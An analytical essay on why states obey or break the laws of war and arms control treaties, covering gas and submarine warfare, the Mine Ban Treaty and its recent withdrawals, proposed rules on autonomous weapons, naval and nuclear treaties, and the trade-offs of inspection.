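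The evidence on whether clarity matters is weaker. The Hague Declaration of 1899 precisely banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas, but it didn't cover other ways of releasing gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders and argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Within eighteen months Germany, Britain and France were all firing gas shells, which plainly broke the rule. In the statistics, when two countries had both ratified a treaty, they reacted about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to obvious ones. But the statistics include only ten such doubtful cases, too few to show whether clarity matters.

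### What ratification changed

Morrow finds that ratifying a treaty affected compliance when he separates the issues, which have very different records. With all issues combined, states that had ratified the relevant treaty fully complied in 41% of cases, and states that had not did so in 40%.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that democracies were more likely to obey a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification alone did not change how other governments behaved. Democracies that had not ratified behaved worst of all. Bombing accounts for about a third of that last result, since democracies ran most of the big bombing campaigns and no treaty covered them. Even without bombing, the pattern suggests that democracies are guided more by their public promises than by general decency, perhaps because voters punish leaders who break those promises. Chilton's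 survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the view that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct. Morrow estimates the increase at 28% to 162%, depending on the type of government and on who else had ratified. On the four issues that officers control, neither side committed any violation in 57% of the pairs where both had ratified, compared with 37% where neither had. Results were worst when only one side had ratified, perhaps because neither side knew what to expect.

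None of this shows that signing a treaty changes what a government wants. Morrow thinks ratification works largely through the selection effect, by revealing which governments already intend to comply. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, concludes that pressing reluctant states to ratify would make ratification less informative. Nearly every state has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so an enemy's ratification is little help in predicting how it will fight.

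Morrow's most striking example is Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4% of its Western prisoners died, compared with about 57% of its Soviet prisoners, or more than three million men. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. The contrast fits Morrow's theory, but Nazi leaders also regarded Soviet people as inferior and planned a war of annihilation against them, so they might well have let Soviet prisoners starve even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

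### How enemies answer violations

Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. In more than 90% of observations, the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level. This could mean that each side punished the other's violations, or that bitter wars make everybody behave badly. Morrow's scores cover whole wars, so they cannot show which side broke the rules first.

The dates of first violations give some evidence of retaliation, though not much. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. But the figures would be the same if both armies had independently begun looting in the first week of an invasion.

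Armies rarely showed restraint when the enemy did not. Morrow found sixteen cases in which one side largely kept a rule while the other flouted it. In most of them, the side that kept the rule could do little to retaliate, as when North Korea faced American bombers. In only seven does a side seem to have chosen restraint, mostly by caring for enemy wounded.

Retaliation usually stayed within the same issue. A side whose prisoners were treated unusually badly did not, as a rule, respond by bombing more cities. Morrow tested 28 such links between issues and found about as many statistically significant ones as chance would produce. Armies could abandon one restraint and still observe another, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that breaking one rule will lead armies to break the rest.

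States that broke a rule usually did so early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month after fighting began. Morrow reasons that a government that sees an advantage in cheating has no reason to wait. He examined seventeen cases in which a side committed frequent serious violations surprisingly early, and judged that in eleven of them the violator stood to gain even if the enemy retaliated. He made those judgments knowing how the wars had gone, which makes them less convincing than a prediction would be.

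### Gas and submarines in the Second World War

Two rules made between the world wars make a good comparison. Both were fairly clear and governed weapons that governments or senior officers controlled, but one largely held between the main powers while the other collapsed almost at once.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases," "all analogous liquids, materials or devices," and bacteriological weapons. This broad wording closed the gap that Germany had used in 1915, because it covered gas released from cylinders as well as gas fired in shells. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a centenary study, traces how the drafters built on earlier treaties' condemnation of chemical warfare.

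In other ways the Protocol demanded little. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* points out that states could still develop, make and stockpile the weapons, and that no one was assigned to check on them. (Later treaties banned the weapons themselves.) Many members also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, or whose allies did, so in practice they had promised only not to be the first. A state that obeyed could keep its gas and retaliate with it, so it lost little if its enemy cheated.

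Italy broke the rule against using gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan broke it in China from 1937, as *U.S. Ratification Failure* recounts. But Britain, France and Germany publicly promised not to use gas in the Second World War, and the Western powers and Germany never used it against each other on the battlefield. Morrow lists a German use of gas against the Soviet Union among the war's rare exceptions.

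Gas seems to have been of limited use against a well-prepared enemy, which made the promise not to use it easier to keep in the Second World War. Soldiers had masks by then, and gas can slow down the army that releases it. But keeping the promise still meant giving up a weapon with some military value. Armies had used more and more gas during the First World War, Churchill wanted to drop it on German cities in response to the V-weapons, and Iraq turned to it in 1983 as Iranian forces gained ground.

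Fear of retaliation explains more, but not everything. Ethiopia and China had no gas to retaliate with, whereas Britain and Germany did. British military planners opposed Churchill's idea partly because they expected Germany to respond in kind. But by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, and the Americans still did not use gas. Roosevelt had publicly renounced first use, and the war ended before an invasion of Japan's main islands could make using gas more tempting.

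Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, argues instead that the habits and beliefs of military organisations matter more than the strength of the international rule. On this view, armies neglected gas because it did not suit the way they liked to fight, while the German navy had built its submarine force around attacking merchant ships.

The submarine rule came from a naval treaty of 1930. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan confirmed it in London in 1936. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near and the weather allowed. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* includes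 Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, which gave up nothing by joining because they had no coast.

The rule put countries with submarines at a great disadvantage. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Down Went McGinty* (1932) explains why. A merchant ship that saw a submarine on the horizon would probably escape, so the submarine had to approach unseen. It then had a few minutes to surface, order the ship to stop and keep it within torpedo range. Even if the ship stopped, the submarine could not legally sink it, because it had nowhere to put the passengers. On the surface, the submarine was also an easy target for any merchant ship with a gun.

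Germany had accepted the rule and said at the start of the war that it would comply. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. The captain had acted against orders, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, but the British took the sinking as the start of an unrestricted campaign. Germany soon loosened its orders until they kept little of the rule.

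The United States abandoned the 1936 rule on submarine warfare within days of Pearl Harbor. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* says American planners had treated unrestricted submarine warfare as a last resort. The navy's lawyers accepted that it broke the rule and prepared justifications, including necessity and reprisal. This is in tension with Legro's account, because the navy had not planned to fight this way but changed its mind almost overnight.

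Military advantage is a better explanation. The submarine rule hurt Germany, the weaker naval power, far more than Britain, which could blockade Germany with surface ships. Britain depended on imports by sea, while Germany soon had few merchant ships on the oceans for Britain to sink in return. In the Pacific, American ships were vulnerable, but Japan mostly did not send its submarines after them. Punishment after the war was no more effective. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rule, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, in part because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

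So clarity and central control were not enough. The two rules differed in how much a side lost by obeying and whether the victim of a violation could retaliate. Conduct at sea still ranks third of eight in Morrow's figures because the average includes many wars in which navies had little reason to sink merchant ships. That average hides the rule's failure in the wars where it mattered most.

Even a rule that armies follow may prevent less harm than their compliance suggests. By the usual estimates, gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War. In the Second World War, air forces that did not use gas burned down cities instead. American incendiary bombs destroyed 22% of the buildings in Fukuoka in one night in June 1945. The Geneva Protocol probably spared many people a horrible death, but it did not restrain the war as a whole.

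### Rules that a losing side would keep

If armies obey only rules that demand little sacrifice, only such rules may seem worth writing. Philosophers have argued over whether limiting the laws of war to those rules would be a concession to human weakness or the right standard for war.

Richard Brandt, in *Utilitarianism and the Rules of War* (1972), asks which rules rational and impartial people would choose for future wars without knowing which side they would be on. They would want to minimize suffering over the long run. They would also know that a country fighting a serious war considers victory vital and will not accept defeat to obey a rule. Brandt therefore holds that the rules must not forbid the force a country needs to win.

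This still rules out a great deal. Murdering prisoners or burning villages in revenge seldom wins wars, so the rules can ban them outright. Where an attack has some military value, Brandt weighs the benefit against the harm. In wars with lower stakes, he would allow an attack only if the expected harm to both sides is less than the value of victory to everyone concerned multiplied by the increase in the probability of victory. For example, if an attack raises that probability by one percentage point, its expected harm must be less than a hundredth of the value of victory.

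The submarine rule fails Brandt's condition, at least as German commanders saw it, because it took away their best hope of defeating Britain. A promise not to use gas first meets the condition more easily, but a desperate country might have broken even that promise. In 1940 British leaders planned to use gas on German troops if they landed in England. The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether Britain would have obeyed the Protocol.

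Each country decides for itself what it needs, so a government that is losing can call almost anything necessary, and it will usually value its own victory very highly. Morrow's data only partly support this worry. Losing sides did commit more violations overall, but he found only nine cases in which the first serious breach on an issue came after more than a year of war. In five of them neither side was clearly ahead, and only one of the nine violators, Serbia in 1915, was clearly losing. Last-minute cheating by desperate losers seems rarer than people assume, perhaps because governments willing to cheat have usually done so already.

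Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) draws a sharper line between the deep morality of war, which concerns what is right, and the laws of war, which are limited to what law can demand. A bank robber who shoots a guard cannot plead self-defence just because the guard was about to shoot. McMahan argues by the same reasoning that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong when they kill soldiers defending themselves against it. The ideal rule would therefore give the two sides different rights.

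McMahan opposes writing this rule into law. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, so both sides would claim the greater rights. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would also have less reason to surrender. He therefore thinks the law should treat both sides alike, even though they are not morally alike. On this view, an obeyable norm can be the best law available and still permit serious wrongs, and a soldier should sometimes refuse to do what the law allows.

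Henry Shue, in *Do We Need a 'Morality of War'?* (2008), denies that there is a deeper morality of war behind the laws. Soldiers in battle cannot find out which of the people shooting at them are morally responsible for an unjust war. A standard that requires them to know this belongs to ordinary life, where courts have time to investigate. For Shue, the morally best rules for war are those that limit the killing under the conditions of war. He accepts that existing law can be criticized, but thinks critics should ask whether a different rule would work better in war.

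McMahan answers part of this well. Soldiers may be excused for fighting if they cannot easily know whether their cause is just, but that does not make an invasion right, and some invasions are plainly unjust even to those taking part. Shue's argument is stronger for battlefield rules, because a soldier in combat has seconds to decide and cannot see whether an enemy is guilty.

McMahan and Shue would also disagree less if soldiers could better judge whether their war is just. McMahan has proposed an impartial international court to rule on this. If soldiers had good reason to trust such a court, the law could require them to refuse to fight in a war the court had ruled unjust. Shue would then have less reason to treat the two sides alike, since his argument rests largely on what soldiers cannot find out.

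## Landmines and autonomous weapons: bans that major powers refuse

Before they went to war, Britain and Germany had both promised not to use gas. The United States, Russia and China have never promised to give up antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In 1997 most other countries banned these mines anyway.

Governments had first tried to deal with mines under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any country that relied on mines could block a ban. In 1996 they settled for a weaker rule, Amended Protocol II, which lets armies keep antipersonnel mines if ordinary detectors can find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves after a set time, and mines laid by hand must either do the same or lie in marked, guarded areas that keep civilians out. States could postpone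 some of these duties for nine years, and Russia, China and Pakistan did.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, wanted a complete ban, and in October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada left the consensus talks and worked with campaign groups and willing smaller states. At the final negotiations, in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The others refused, the Americans stayed out, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December.

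Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they may not attach reservations. They may not lay mines even against an enemy that does, which makes the treaty stricter than the Geneva Protocol was for the many members that kept the right to retaliate with gas.

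### What members gave up

The treaty's negotiators kept the rule strict even though this meant the strongest states would not join, yet most of the world did. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the campaign behind the ban, counts 166 members in November 2025. Of these, 94 had destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Only Greece, with about 260,000 mines, and Ukraine, with about 3.4 million, still had stocks to destroy. Their deadlines had passed in 2008 and 2010, respectively.

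The selection effect again explains part of this record. Another 67 members had never owned any mines, apart from some kept for training, and some of the 55 million were probably obsolete. But other members made a sacrifice. Finland had long planned to use mines against a Russian invasion, and it destroyed about a million of them after it joined in 2012.

Casualties soon fell. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *1999-2013 Casualty Trends* covers 31 member states with large numbers of survivors. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 27,674 people there in 1999–2003, 19,490 in 2004–2008 and 13,224 in 2009–2013. The true numbers are higher, especially for the early years, because many accidents went unrecorded.

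The ban does not explain the whole decline. Wars ended in several of these countries, and a government is more likely to give up mines once it has stopped fighting. In Afghanistan, Colombia and Turkey, casualties rose again when fighting intensified. But one comparison favours the ban. Peace alone should have reduced casualties from both antipersonnel mines and antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Between 2004 and 2013, antipersonnel mine casualties in the 31 countries fell sharply, while antivehicle mine casualties stayed at about the same level.

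Worldwide, the improvement did not last. Swissinfo's *Recent rise in landmine casualty rates is a ‘disturbing trend’* (2019) gives a total of 3,457 recorded casualties in 2013. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *How many people were injured or killed by mines, cluster munitions* shows a peak of 9,437 in 2016. The total in 2025 was 6,929, the highest since 2020.

These totals are a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty. They include casualties from unexploded bombs and shells, which the treaty does not cover, and from home-made mines laid by armed groups, which cannot join it. Home-made mines caused over half of the casualties in 2018. Based on the figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. Casualties in Syria rose largely because people were returning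 to mined land after the Assad government fell.

Clearing mined land also depends on money, and the United States, which never joined the ban, has been one of the largest donors. It froze its funding in 2025, and UN News (2025) describes how heavily mine clearance had come to rely on that money. If casualties rise in the next few years, some of the increase may be due to the funding freeze rather than any weakness in the ban.

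### Did the ban restrain countries outside it?

Supporters of the ban say it also influences countries that haven't joined, because a total ban stigmatizes the weapon itself. In their view, this stigma can make a country avoid a weapon it is legally free to use, and it harms the reputation of even a powerful state that uses one.

Exports are the best evidence that the mine ban treaty influenced states outside it. At least nine non-members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, formally stopped exporting antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC's monitor conclusively documented no transfers between states from its first publication in 1999 until late 2024. However, the American export moratorium began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign against mines may have produced both.

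Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States also stopped producing mines without joining the treaty, at least for a time. The only known manufacturer in Singapore, another non-member, announced in 2015 that it had left the business. American policy has been less steady. ICBL-CMC took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 when the Trump administration relaxed the policy, and removed it again in 2022. In November 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to its own 2022 policy.

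A corrected estimate for China could explain nearly all of the reported fall in landmine stockpiles among countries outside the mine ban treaty. ICBL-CMC estimated that these countries held about 160 million mines in 1999 and fewer than 50 million in 2025, a drop of at least 110 million. It had once put China's stockpile alone at 110 million, but China told it in 2014 that the number was under five million.

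UN votes are also ambiguous. The General Assembly passes a resolution supporting the treaty every year, and no country voted against it from 1997 to 2022. Governments that refused to join the treaty abstained, and several said they shared its humanitarian aims but had special security needs. This suggests they found mines embarrassing to defend. In 2024, however, Russia voted against the resolution.

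The record is mixed on the most important question, whether non-members laid fewer mines. American forces used mines in the Gulf War of 1991 but not in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Stigma may have contributed, though commanders also disliked mines because they hindered a fast advance. India and Pakistan mined their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since 1999, and Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022. Stigma seems to have deterred armies only where mines were of little use to them.

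The weaker rule, Amended Protocol II, has not clearly worked better. Russia, India and Pakistan all accepted it, but Russia has nonetheless contaminated vast areas of Ukraine with mines, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to keep civilians out of minefields.

### Russia's neighbours leave

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave as well. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing situation.

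A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls these the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lebanon has since joined, but none of the five had returned by November 2026, when the treaty had 162 members. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had already said they intended to make mines again, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Europe was again planning for them.

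Critics of strict rules can say that the ban required too much, because it has no exception for a small country with a large, hostile neighbour that uses mines. The five obeyed the ban while they felt fairly safe and left when they could imagine needing mines, and a ban on a weapon of war isn't worth much if it only holds in peacetime.

But the military case for leaving was weaker than this suggests. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against withdrawal, and their commander said that far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as critical. Fear of Russia clearly mattered, but it did not dictate the decision. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the treaty and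 criticised the departures.

The exit rules may also have pushed some members to leave in peacetime. To keep members from quitting during a war, the treaty binds any member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends until the war is over. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave beforehand, even if its generals don't yet want mines.

In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. It argued that it had relied on security assurances when it joined, and that Russia later broke them. ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty permits no suspension and was meant for exactly such wars. By then Ukraine had received American mines, and there were growing signs that it was using mines itself. Many member states expressed concern about the transfers and about withdrawals from the treaty, but ICBL-CMC calls the overall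 reaction "relatively muted", and nobody imposed a serious penalty.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the five countries left because the threat changed, rather than because the ban was too strict from the start. Finland and Poland kept to it for more than a decade, including three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and all five withdrew legally. Some of the ban's effects will also outlast their membership. Withdrawing does not give Finland back the million mines it destroyed, and all five countries are still bound by Amended Protocol II. It is impossible to know whether a looser treaty would have kept them. One that allowed fenced minefields on dangerous borders might have, but it would also have given many other countries a reason to keep their mines.

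### A ban and a declaration on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. A landmine is a crude example, because the victim's footstep sets it off. Newer examples include drones that use software to recognise a target and steer towards it.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross made an influential proposal for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. The treaty would require human supervision of other autonomous weapons and limit what they may attack, and where and for how long they may operate. More than 120 countries have supported negotiating binding rules of some kind, but the United States and Russia have opposed a new treaty. China has said it favours a ban, but in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly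 that few armies would want one. Under its definition, an unacceptable weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once launched.

The modest alternative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Endorsing states say they will check whether their systems are lawful, test them and train the people who use them. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. Its first version said humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that line from the version it opened to other countries later that year.

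More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration. Russia and China, the main rivals of the country that wrote it, have not, so weakening the rule did not win their support.

| Rule | What it asks | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Detectable mines that destroy themselves or lie in guarded areas | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | No antipersonnel mines at all | Refused | Refused | Refused |
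| Declaration on military AI (2023) | Legal review, testing, training and oversight | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The declaration required little of the United States that it was not already doing. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons. Six months after the United States launched the declaration, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. This did not violate the declaration, which does not limit how many such weapons a country builds or what they may attack. The declaration may have led some smaller countries to adopt testing or review procedures, but it is hard to identify a weapon that any country gave up because of it.

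The UN talks on a stronger rule take place under the same convention that the mine campaigners abandoned, which works by consensus. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a mandate to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, binding or not, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. Even complete success would have provided only a basis for negotiating a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries said the group's draft was already good enough to start negotiations.

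The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been more supportive. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three. When its disarmament committee took up a similar resolution in November 2025, the United States voted no as well. Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that object, as happened with the mine ban.

### Would a ban without them be worth having?

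The best argument for adopting a total ban that major powers refuse is that it is easy to understand and leaves little room for excuses. If the mine campaigners had given the United States its exception for Korea, other countries with dangerous borders would have asked for one too. A simple ban also puts pressure on people other than heads of government. Manufacturers worry about their reputation, allies refuse to help, and opponents at home have a clear demand to make. Powerful states also change their minds, as American policy on mines shows, and an existing ban gives a sympathetic government something to join.

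The best argument against a ban that major powers refuse is that it mainly binds states that would have refrained from using the weapon anyway. Russia, Pakistan, India, China and the United States hold the five largest known stockpiles of antipersonnel mines, about 45 million in total, and none of them belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. Dozens of the treaty's members never had any mines to give up, and some members left when they came to think they might need mines.

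This objection goes too far for landmines. Mines had maimed many people in Angola, Cambodia, Colombia and Afghanistan, and all four countries joined the ban. Dozens of armies gave up mines they owned and might have used. The ban did a lot of good without the major powers, mostly in its member states, because much of the harm from mines occurred there.

The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons. Many armies could do without antipersonnel mines by 1997, but autonomy is becoming more useful because a drone that finds its own target can keep going when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would also remain exposed to those of countries that did not. Stigma would be less effective too, because violations would be harder to identify. People can recognize a mine injury without an inspector, but a drone strike looks much the same whether a person or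 a program chose the target, and a software update can switch a drone from one method to the other.

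## Arms control treaties: limits, cheating and inspection

A battleship is much harder to hide than the software in a drone. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total weight of each navy's largest warships and the size of each ship. The five countries largely stopped building battleships for ten years. The United States scrapped eleven large warships it had already started, one of them about three-quarters finished. According to Downs and colleagues, scholars agree that the treaty was the most ambitious arms control treaty ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

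The treaty let the United States turn two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The finished ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, weighed closer to 36,000. American officials relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, although the clause dealt with refitting existing ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons. Japan's *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%, which puts them at about 12,000.

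Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. It does not belong on the list because Japan gave the required notice in December 1934 and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, before shipbuilders laid down the ship in November 1937. Without the *Yamato*, the largest overrun among these examples is a fifth.

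Some violations were deliberate, but the treaty still changed what navies built. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit it and a later naval treaty with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

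The first agreements to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles required much less. SALT I, from 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both could add missiles on submarines and improve the ones they had. SALT II, from 1979, required significant cuts in launchers or bombers, but it also allowed 40% more land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads by 1985. With the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers as well, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50–70%. The United States never ratified SALT II, yet both sides mostly kept to it for several years. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what both sides already planned to build, which suggests that complying took little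 restraint.

START, signed in 1991, went deeper, cutting the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and their warheads by about 40%. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had already eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Both sides carried out these cuts, so strict rules can work between rivals. However, the Soviet Union was collapsing when it signed START, and Downs and colleagues point out that nobody would judge NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. Their objection is weaker for the INF Treaty, which Soviet leaders signed four years before their country broke up.

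The INF Treaty failed much later. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but five years of complaints did not persuade Russia to give it up.

### Two total bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are about equally strict. Each forbids its members to develop, make or keep an entire class of weapon, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

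The Soviet Union helped write the biological treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for a civilian medical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious, but the treaty's main remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

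Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, eleven years late. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, also destroyed everything it had declared.

Strictness cannot explain the difference between these records, because the two bans are equally strict. Inspection explains it better, but not completely. The timing also differed, since the Soviet Union broke the biological treaty during the Cold War and the chemical treaty came after it. In addition, Congress ordered the army in 1985, before the chemical treaty existed, to destroy most of the United States' chemical weapons, though partly to make way for newer ones. Some of the 72,304 tonnes would therefore have been destroyed without the treaty, which is another example of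 the selection effect.

Inspectors were also much better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but its air force attacked a town with sarin in 2017. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

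Inspectors might have struggled even more with Biopreparat. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The building around it may also contain valuable commercial secrets. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, but their talks failed in 2001, partly over protecting commercial secrets and research into defences against biological attack. The lack of inspectors made Soviet cheating easier, but it was not simply an oversight that better drafting would have fixed.

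### Why a state that is not cheating may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an enemy attack. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state with nothing to hide could let inspectors look anywhere.

Their model has two states, A and B. B can try to build a new weapon. A can respond by attacking B or by arming itself, and either response is costly. Both states would be better off with a deal in which B does not arm and A rewards it, for instance by lifting sanctions.

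The following example illustrates their formulas with invented numbers and ignores the small discount for time. The two states would lose 10 in total from a conflict, so a deal saves 10. B spends 1 on each attempt to arm, which has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 40 to B. An attempt is therefore worth 3 to B on average (10% of 40, minus the 1 spent).

B has to weigh this against the reward for complying, which can be worth up to 10. B loses the reward if A catches it, or if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon. The deal holds if the chance of losing the reward is at least 30%, since 30% of 10 is 3. The attempt succeeds 10% of the time, so to reach 30%, A must detect at least 22% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If B's chance of success were 20% instead, A would have to detect at least 62.5% of them.

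Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with spies and satellites, B does not have to let anyone in.

If A cannot, B must admit inspectors, who may learn where B is vulnerable. B could always expel them and try to arm openly, which is worth 3, so it needs at least 3 from the deal. That leaves A with at most 7 of the 10. If the inspectors' discoveries would improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than 7, A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. B would foresee this and refuse to let them in. Coe and Vaynman call this second condition, that inspections must not make an attack worthwhile, the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements, and sometimes none does.

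If inspectors learned nothing that would help A in a conflict, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let them inspect everything.

In the model, a stricter rule can also be harder to verify. An agreement that allowed a technically advanced state a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than one that allowed it none, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the legal number is zero.

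### Palaces, empty stores and missile factories

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most dramatic case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

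American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted inspections if inspections had not put it in danger, and that there would then have been no war. Their claim that Iraq would have accepted inspections is convincing, but their claim that this would have prevented the war assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a US government that was already trying to remove Saddam.

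The model also helps explain why the powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could follow their construction. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Checking those limits would have taken inspectors on the ground, as the Allies had used in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and one minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to other countries. If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

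The *Yamato* is an exception to the claim that navies could watch each other. Japan hid the ship's true size and the calibre of its guns from other navies until well into the Second World War, although the British Admiralty had been sure that spies would soon notice any large excess. If the treaty had still been in force, its biggest violation might have gone undetected.

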